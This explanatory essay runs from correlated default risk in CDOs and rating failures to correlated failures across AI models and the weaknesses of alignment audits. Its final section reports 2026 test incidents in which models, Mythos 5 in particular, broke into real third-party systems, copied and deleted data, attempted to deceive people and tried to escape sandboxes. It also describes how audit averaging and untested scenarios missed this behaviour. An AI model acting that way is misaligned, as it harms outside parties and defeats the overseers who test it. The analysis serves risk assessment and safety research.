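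If the bonds are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche 1%. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10% of the time. The two figures add up to 20% in either case because dividing a pool into tranches redistributes the risk without reducing it. The correlation between defaults determines how much safer the senior tranche is than the bonds.

Banks could also repeat the process to make what bankers called a CDO-squared. Two junior tranches from separate pools, each with a 19% chance of failing, can go into a new pool with its own senior tranche. If all the loans default independently, the new senior tranche has only a 3.6% chance of failing.

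Rating agencies gave each tranche a letter grade on the scale they already used for company bonds, where AAA is the top grade and BBB− the lowest that counts as investment grade. A tranche's grade summarises the tail of the whole pool's loss distribution, so it depends on how the loans' defaults are related, which an agency doesn't need to know when grading a single company. Grading at the top of the scale also requires great precision. In the historical figures that Fitch, one of the three main agencies, used for its CDO model, the ten grades from AAA to BBB− covered annual default rates from only 0.02% to 0.75%.

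Issuers made the senior tranche as large as they could while keeping its AAA rating, according to Donnelly and Embrechts, so it might only just qualify. This tranche typically made up about 80% of the pool. By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the US were rated AAA. Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide had that rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

### Small errors and lost grades

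Coval and colleagues simulated how easily a tranche could lose its grade. They set up 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it did. The correlation between defaults in the same pool was 20%, measured on a different scale from the asset correlations above. The junior tranche of each pool took losses up to 6%, the mezzanine tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took losses above 12%. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points.

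The table shows how the grades changed when one assumption changed, leaving out plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Original grade | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |
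| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |

When the default probability doubled to 10%, the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO (first row) lost its AAA grade, but its expected payoff fell by only 0.01%. The grade changed because the grades are so close together, and an investor who held on would have lost almost nothing. The same doubling halved the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche, which had also started at AAA.

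The difference comes from how thin the tranches are. With half of each defaulted bond recovered, a pool's mezzanine tranche starts to lose money when 12% of the bonds default and is worthless at 24%. A 12% default rate is far above the expected rate if the default probability is 5%, but only slightly above it if the probability is 10%, so many of the 40 pools can then reach it. The simulation also made the favorable assumption that the pools were independent of one another, while many real CDO-squareds contained tranches of American mortgage pools that were all exposed to falling house prices.

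A letter grade also leaves out the economic conditions in which a security is likely to fail. A company may default because of its own mistakes in an otherwise good year. In a large pool such mistakes average out, so a senior tranche fails only in a severe slump, when its owner's other investments are probably doing badly too. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to catastrophe bonds for the economy, and argue that buyers should have demanded much higher returns on them than on company bonds with the same grade. Buyers couldn't have learned this from the default probability alone, even if it had been estimated perfectly.

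### What happened after 2007

CDOs backed by pools of mortgages, credit card debt and car loans performed worst. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007, and rating agencies later cut 27 of them to "junk" (below BBB−). In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs of this kind, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA. An index of 20 BBB-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Many CDOs with AAA senior tranches held securities like these.

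These figures, which Coval and colleagues collected, run only to mid-2008 and mostly cover downgrades and market prices. Market prices can fall much further than the payments an investor eventually receives. But the figures fit the simulation fairly well, because the products that had been through the process twice did worst.

Part of the reason was that the mortgages in a pool often came from the same areas and years, so they tended to default together. But the other inputs were also wrong. Lending standards had fallen, subprime loans had little history to learn from, and forced sales reduced what lenders recovered. In a call in March 2007, Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year. Fitch said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Moody's later admitted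 that a software bug had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

It is hard to say how much of the damage each error did, because a fall in house prices both raises every borrower's chance of default and makes the defaults coincide. In Vasicek's model with an asset correlation of 0.2, a year in which at least 14.6% of loans default happens once in 1,000 years if the true default probability is 1%, and about once in 150 years if that probability is 2%. We can't tell from one bad year whether the lender was very unlucky or had the probability wrong.

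Issuers of securities paid the agencies to grade them, and the agencies also advised issuers on how to structure the products they then graded. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from company bonds. A US Securities and Exchange Commission investigation found an analyst at one agency complaining that its model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Agencies had much more room for judgement in grading tranches than in grading ordinary bonds. A small change in an assumed correlation could move a tranche by several grades, and issuers could redesign the tranche until it passed. A committee of central banks gave too little weight to this in 2005, when it concluded that the conflict of interest was no worse than for ordinary bonds, which issuers also paid to have graded, and that agencies had their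 reputations to protect.

### Did practitioners already know?

Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for bringing down the financial system and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about it. Donnelly and Embrechts call such criticism unjustified, although they think the model was too simple. In their view, misuse of mathematics was at most a partial cause of the crisis, and many people in universities and banks had pointed out the flaws.

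If the model were right, a single correlation would explain the prices of all the tranches of a pool, because correlation is a property of the pool. In practice, matching each tranche's price took a different correlation. Hedge funds still used the model to offset bets on the riskiest tranche with positions in the mezzanine one. When agencies downgraded Ford and General Motors on 5 May 2005, mezzanine prices moved against the funds, and the hedges added to their losses. *The Wall Street Journal* explained the model's limits in a front-page article that year, well before the crisis began.

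For *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) interviewed modellers at banks and funds, including eight before the crisis. Of those eight, five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula and four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. They kept using it because of how banks worked. A bank could credit a trader with a deal's expected future profit on the first day, but only if its accountants accepted the valuation, and accountants preferred a model that everyone used. Risk controllers tended to treat a trader's hedges as too risky if they differed from the standard model's. The model also gave banks a common language for discussing prices.

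Five interviews are a small sample, but criticism of the model made before the crash can't have been an excuse for it. The evidence that anyone else understood the problem is much weaker. Coval and colleagues found little sign that the agencies, the investors who relied on them, or the regulators who tied banks' capital requirements to the grades understood how fragile the grades were. Donnelly and Embrechts calculated that an investor who wanted to check the grade of a CDO-squared might have needed to read 22,500 pages of contracts.

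Incentives also explain why replacing the copula alone might not have helped much. Donnelly and Embrechts think many buyers would have avoided AAA tranches if they had tested them with a copula such as the Gumbel, and that seems plausible. But a model with a Gumbel copula would still have started from default probabilities that were too low if it assumed house prices would keep rising.

### When nobody knows how the risks are linked

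When there is no good basis for choosing a correlation or a copula, an analyst can still ask what best and worst results the separate risks allow.

If 100 loans each have a 1% chance of default, the most favourable arrangement is that exactly one defaults every year, with each loan equally likely to be the one. The default rate is then always 1%. In the least favourable arrangement, as in portfolio B, all 100 default together in 1% of years, so the default rate in the worst year in 1,000 is 100%. All the rates in the earlier table, from 1% to 31.6%, fall within these limits.

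Perfect dependence isn't always the worst case for VaR. If 100 loans each default in 1% of years and always default together, their VaR at the 97.5% level is zero, because losses occur in only 1% of years. The worst case is that a random 39 of them default together in 2.56% of years, which gives a VaR of 39 loans. Each loan's own VaR is zero, so the sum of the separate VaRs is zero too. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because its worst case is always perfect dependence, where it equals the sum of the loans' separate expected shortfalls, which is 40 loans in this example.

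For larger and more varied portfolios, Embrechts, Giovanni Puccetti and Ludger Rüschendorf developed an algorithm that approximates the upper and lower limits for VaR. It puts each risk's possible losses in a column and repeatedly reorders the losses within each column, so that the largest are in the rows where the other columns have the smallest totals. For the upper limit, it reorders only the tail losses, to make their row totals as even as possible and so raise the smallest total.

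Embrechts describes how banks often calculated a single capital figure for operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems. A bank estimated a 99.9% VaR for each of eight business lines, added the eight figures, and often subtracted 10% to 30% for diversification. He questions whether the result is reliable. The discount assumes that bad years in different business lines rarely coincide, and even the undiscounted sum can be too low, as it was for the 100 loans.

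Knowing the correlation doesn't necessarily tell us how two losses move together either. Embrechts gives an example with two log-normal losses (their logarithms follow a bell curve), one much more variable than the other. No joint distribution of the two has a correlation of 0.7, and infinitely many have a correlation of 0.6. The highest possible correlation is about 0.67, which could be mistaken for a fairly strong but imperfect link, even though these losses reach it only when they always rise and fall together.

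Knowing which risks share a cause can help more. Suppose the 100 loans fall into ten groups of ten, and the lender has good reason to think the groups are independent. Even if every group defaults as a block, two or more blocks default in about 0.4% of years and three or more in only about 0.01%. The default rate in the worst year in 1,000 is then 20% instead of 100%, and the lender can work this out without estimating any correlations.

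## Whether AI models fail together

A bank could group its AI models, as the lender grouped its loans, if it knew which ones share a cause of failure. But with AI, the possible causes are much easier to list than to measure.

### What AI systems can share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems may share when one writes software and the other checks it. The table adapts that list to any group of systems and adds vendor outages.

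| Common cause | How it could make several systems fail together |
|---|---|
| Base model | Products built on one trained model inherit its mistakes, and an attack on one may work on the others |
| Training data | Models from different companies learn the same errors from the same public text |
| Safety training | Models learn similar habits about which requests to refuse |
| Vendor | One outage or faulty update reaches every system that uses the vendor |
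| Tools and instructions | A malicious document that hijacks one AI agent can hijack every agent with the same set-up |
| Tests and judge models | The same weakness gets past every check |

Buying from a second vendor protects against an outage, but both vendors probably trained their models on much of the same text.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that models trained on the same data can fail together even if each one is accurate. Suppose one loan applicant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group. A set of 10,000 past applications has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. If 20 lenders train their models on the same set and it lacks the group, all 20 may reject the same good applicants, though this lowers each model's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. If each lender had its own independent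 set of the same size, the chance that all 20 sets lacked the group would be 0.37²⁰, or about two in a billion. Retraining on the shared set with a different random starting point wouldn't help, because the set has no examples from the group.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems that share only some components, such as a dataset or a base model.

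Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens, a harm the farming comparison leaves out. This can occur even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one user. If two employers use the same algorithm and it underrates a good candidate, both pass that person over. A second opinion with different errors might have caught the mistake.

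However, using several models can reduce accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find that the argument from better information favours several algorithms provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. Suppose a bank can choose between one model that is right 99% of the time and a majority vote of three that are each right 95% of the time. If the three make independent errors, the vote is right 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the single model. If their errors overlap much, the single model is more accurate.

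### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of such overlaps is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
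|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Their errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 between models.

Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Agreement was also much higher between more accurate models. On HELM, it was 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, but sharing a company raised it by only 2 points. A bank that buys the best model from each of several vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so they could still fail together less often overall.

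Some links between models would be hard for a buyer to discover. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A model inventory that records only vendors would list these two as unrelated.

Shared errors also distort the scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. As a result, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. AILuminate and SHARP rely on AI judges, so a model could look safe because a judge shares its blind spot.

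### How many opinions a panel is worth

If n models have an average correlation of r between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the nine judge models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent members, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

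Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because their errors also depend on the outcomes, which are the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always make identical errors, however the coin lands.

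A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right on a test of Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

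The effective number measures how much a panel reduces ordinary errors, but not how often every member fails at once. Similarly, correlation alone couldn't determine the worst year for a pool of loans. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested this on 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. The excess is based on only 17 problems, and it appeared in other open-ended maths but not across subjects. If the answer key was wrong for some of the 17, every good model would also have been marked wrong on them.

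### Which kinds of variety help

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which models will fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected about 50 replies to each, and compared the replies in two ways. One measured how similar their meanings were. The other used a file-compression program:

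distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed size of a text, and xy is reply x followed by reply y. If the two replies follow the same patterns, they take up little more space compressed together than one does alone, so the distance is small. Tieman and Markou removed the part of the distance that comes from how often each character appears. They treat the remainder as a sign of how differently two models produce text.

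They compared both measures with the models' shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs of models with a larger compression distance failed together less on all ten, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216. After adjusting only for accuracy, difference in meaning had no clear relationship with joint failure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

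A buyer could use this method without access to a model's weights or training data. But the study only observed existing pairs of models, and nobody has yet shown that a group of models chosen for their compression distance is more reliable.

### Twenty-seven programs and one missile

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether combining different versions of a program reduces failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

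*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

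Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight failed together on two of the tests. The programmers had made the same mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle at one of them, which must be 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Programmers at different universities also made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these shared mistakes.

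Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded that voting might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted, not that voting was useless.

### The experiment with AI programmers

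Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents made 69 attempts across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of those attempts passed the first 200 tests.

| In a million tests | 27 student versions | 48 AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
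| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | About 126 | 115 |

The AI versions were more reliable on average, but they also failed together too often. Their main shared mistake was again in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost in a line.

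Ron and colleagues then tried voting in every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 per version to 131 per group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They reasonably conclude that voting is useful, but the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures if the versions had failed independently. About a third of the versions failed on the same 419 tests, so groups made up of three of those versions still failed all 419.

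Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

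Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The study's overlap score was 3.39 on edge cases and 2.04 on ordinary tests, but this score also grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. After adjusting for this, the correlations are roughly 0.77 and 0.68, so the overlap seems to get worse on difficult inputs, but by much less than the difference in raw scores.

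### Are some questions just hard?

All these comparisons need a baseline for how often independent models would fail together, and the usual baselines may be too simple. Suppose two unrelated models each get 2% of the easy questions wrong and 40% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each model's overall error rate is 21%, so a baseline that uses only the overall rates predicts that both will be wrong on 0.21² = 4.4% of the questions. Both will actually be wrong on (0.02² + 0.40²) / 2 = 8.0% of them, nearly twice as many, because the same questions are hard for both models.

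Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this matters in practice. Garg was also an author of the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan of the 2021 paper on monoculture, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

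P(model j is right on question i) = N(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

N is again the cumulative normal distribution, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues applied this formula to each answer option, so the method could also account for tempting wrong answers. Once they included difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

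They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any agreement. Moreover, the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it simply look hard. This makes monoculture hardest to detect where it is strongest. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, but correlations among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

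Some evidence still points to shared causes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than their accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, but they could not tell whether the same is true of HELM. In the code experiments, voting among five programs helped less when they all came from one model than when they came from a mixture of models. The set of problems was the same in both cases, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

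The count of joint failures also matters to somebody managing risk, whichever baseline is used. Knight and Leveson made this point in 1986. A system that relies on voting fails when most of its versions fail together, and the effect on the user is the same whether the cause was shared training or a hard problem. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If the models share a lineage, a model from elsewhere may help. If the task is hard for every model, the organisation needs a different kind of check, such as a conventional program with fixed rules or a person who hasn't seen the model's answer.

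### What would count as evidence of joint disaster

Most of these studies count common, harmless errors on exam questions or programming exercises, and such errors can't show how closely severe failures are linked. Agreement on wrong answers is therefore not yet evidence that AI systems will fail catastrophically together.

The studies also give every model the same input, while a bank's models mostly do different jobs. A chatbot and a fraud detector could share many misconceptions and still never fail on the same day. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together across all three roles, and acknowledges that nobody has directly measured this.

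The most direct evidence would be a record of severe failures in real use, with the time, the cause, the systems affected and how heavily people were using them. A single organisation would need to keep this record for a very long time. If two systems each have a severe failure on 1% of days, and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at the extreme reliability required. Pooling records from 100 banks would help, but if all 100 use the same vendor, one outage could produce 100 entries for a single event.

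Planted faults can provide evidence sooner. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of a builder's own flaws that a checker misses by the share of independently planted flaws that it misses. If an AI reviewer misses 30% of the flaws that an AI programmer introduces but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two systems share a blind spot. An organisation can also disconnect a common vendor or data feed in a test environment and count how many systems stop working. That test gives a result without a 27-year wait, but it covers only the causes somebody thought to try.

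## Alignment scores and the incidents they did not predict

Alignment tests, like the test of disconnecting a shared vendor, cover only the causes of failure that somebody thought to try. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment as whether an AI model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. In the summer of 2026, AISI, which tests advanced models, and the AI company Anthropic each found that models had acted against real people and organisations during tests. The model that behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5, had scored about as well as its predecessor on Anthropic's own alignment tests. Anthropic has since published enough detail for outsiders to examine why those tests missed the problem.

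### From transcripts to a headline

Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit on its new models. An auditor model invents a scenario and simulates everything in it, including the user's messages and the output of software tools. The model under test responds, sometimes over many steps. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on many kinds of behaviour. For harmful behaviours, 1 is the best score. Anthropic averages each behaviour's scores across all scenarios.

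If the judge reads 60 transcripts, the average score is 1.15 whether one scores 10 and the rest score 1, or nine score 2 and the rest score 1. The scale makes this worse because it stops at 10. A run that wipes a hospital's records can't score higher than any other run that scores 10, which limits how much the worst failures can raise the average.

Anthropic used a different rule to draw an overall conclusion from these averages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered to a limited group of partners in April, describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far "by essentially all available measures". A model fits that description only if it does better than earlier ones on nearly every measure, so a good honesty score can't make up for a bad recklessness score. But each measure is still an average, so good results in some scenarios can offset bad results in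 others.

The card's alignment chapter is about 90 pages long and includes detailed results and case studies of destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. It opens with a warning about rare, reckless actions by a highly capable model. A director who read the chapter would have known what kind of failure to worry about, which the headline description "best-aligned" doesn't convey.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

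On the same day, Anthropic published a second assessment of Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". To reach that rating, the company considered separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. The audit mainly provides evidence about the first.

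*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of the system card, gives three reasons why the best-aligned model could also pose the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong. It tends to choose complicated methods that are hard to follow at a glance. And because it needs less help, people supervise it less.

The digest reports destructive actions in 0.8% of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 8.2% and 25.0% for earlier models. Expected harm also depends on exposure and severity, so the fall from 8.2% to 0.8% would bring almost no benefit if the new model did five times as much unsupervised work and each failure did twice the damage. Those multipliers are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but they show that the two verdicts are compatible. They also show that an organisation can't infer lower risk from a better audit score unless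 it uses the new model in the same way as the old one.

Anthropic also said in April that it thought misbehaviour limited to certain contexts would seldom coincide with a good opportunity to do damage, though it didn't rule this out. A short review had already missed serious problems in Mythos Preview. An early version passed a 24-hour review before Anthropic let staff use it widely, but the worst behaviour surfaced only later, in internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the US think tank IST. Nearly all the severe cases involved early versions, and Anthropic considered the final one greatly improved.

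### What the companies and AISI found

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). TechSpot reported that Anthropic found three incidents, spanning six runs, among 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later found a fourth in records that its first search had missed.

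All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. A separate incident happened in tests by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In both sets of tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that come with the models' public versions.

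| Tests | Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Mythos 5 | 1 | Affected 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic's | Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic's | Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |
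| Anthropic's | Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| AISI's | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 17 actions, including attempts to deceive real people, with no resulting harm found |
| AISI's | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2 actions, with no resulting harm found |
| AISI's | Five other models | 0 of 44 | None |

The count of nine in 43 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It fits AISI's total of ten runs, one of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident was the third such disclosure in three weeks, according to The Record.

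The seven models AISI tested are a small real example of portfolio C, where one bad model was hidden among good ones. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. The rate across all 122 runs was 8%, and the simple average of the seven models' rates was only 3.4%. A buyer who saw only one of these two combined figures would have had no reason to single out Mythos 5.

The failures were also linked. The same outside partner had built all four exercises in Anthropic's incidents, so one supplier's mistake exposed four different models. A table with one row per model would not have shown this common cause. In AISI's tests, later runs found and reused material that an earlier run had left online, so the nine Mythos 5 failures weren't independent, and the 21% estimate is less certain than it looks.

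Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. According to its September assessment, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring, although Claude might share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, and six in 141,006 is one in 23,500. Neither figure estimates how often a model misbehaves once a hacking exercise has gone wrong and the model has internet access, because very few of the transcripts contained that situation. AISI's runs contained a similar situation, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in it about one time in five.

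### The two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on exercises designed to teach limits. In one type, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. Anthropic had some weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, so it left them out of the second version's training. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions.

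The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests. But it scored about as well as Mythos Preview, and the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The company wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present.

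An alignment score may have failed to predict an incident because averaging hid a warning sign in the results, because the tests never included the dangerous situation, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently.

### Whether averaging hid a warning

The slightly worse result is the best evidence that averaging played a part. Suppose a model scores a perfect 1 on 199 of an audit's 200 scenarios. In the last one, it scores 10 in 82% of runs and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.04. If it scored 10 in only 30% of those runs, its average would be 1.01. No company would hold back a popular model over a gap this small, which would easily be lost in the variation between training runs.

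Something similar may have happened with Mythos 5. After the incidents, Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, its term for reading the evidence in a way that justifies carrying on. It ran them on Mythos 5 and on a sister version trained with more of the exercises about limits. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the sister version 2.8, a much clearer gap than the "small regression" in the original tests. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Anthropic had expanded its set of exercises by then.

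Even on this targeted average, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored about 4.5 to 4.7, worse than Mythos 5, and several older models scored worse still. Yet when Anthropic simulated a broken hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was by far the most harmful of eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in that exercise, and the share in which it tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated test environment) during ordinary coding work. The last column is the simple average of the two.

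| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave sandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 38.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 48.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 70.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 19% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 23% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 16.5% |

Mythos 5.1 has the best average because it never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did severe harm in the hacking exercise nearly three times as often as Sonnet 5. A company choosing a model for security work by the average in the last column could easily pick the wrong one. Mythos 5 has the worst average by a wide margin, and averaging only two scenarios wouldn't have hidden its poor result.

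Averaging therefore probably weakened an already faint warning, but there is no sign that the original audit contained a severe failure that the average concealed.

### The situation nobody had tested

Anthropic points mainly to a gap in the tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

If the audit had included this situation, the behaviour would have been hard to miss. At the 21% rate in AISI's runs, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in 20 independent runs is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%. The failure was common once the situation arose, unlike the one-in-a-million failures that no practical test would reveal.

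Sampling real conversations, as the forecasts for three GPT-5 models did, probably wouldn't have covered these conditions either, because ordinary users don't give a model a broken hacking exercise, switch off its safeguards and leave it to work for ten hours or more.

This explanation is less clear-cut than it seems in hindsight. Anthropic designed its simulated exercise after reading the transcripts of the incidents, and the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions occur in real use. The impossible task wasn't the whole cause either, since in some of AISI's runs Mythos 5 acted the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

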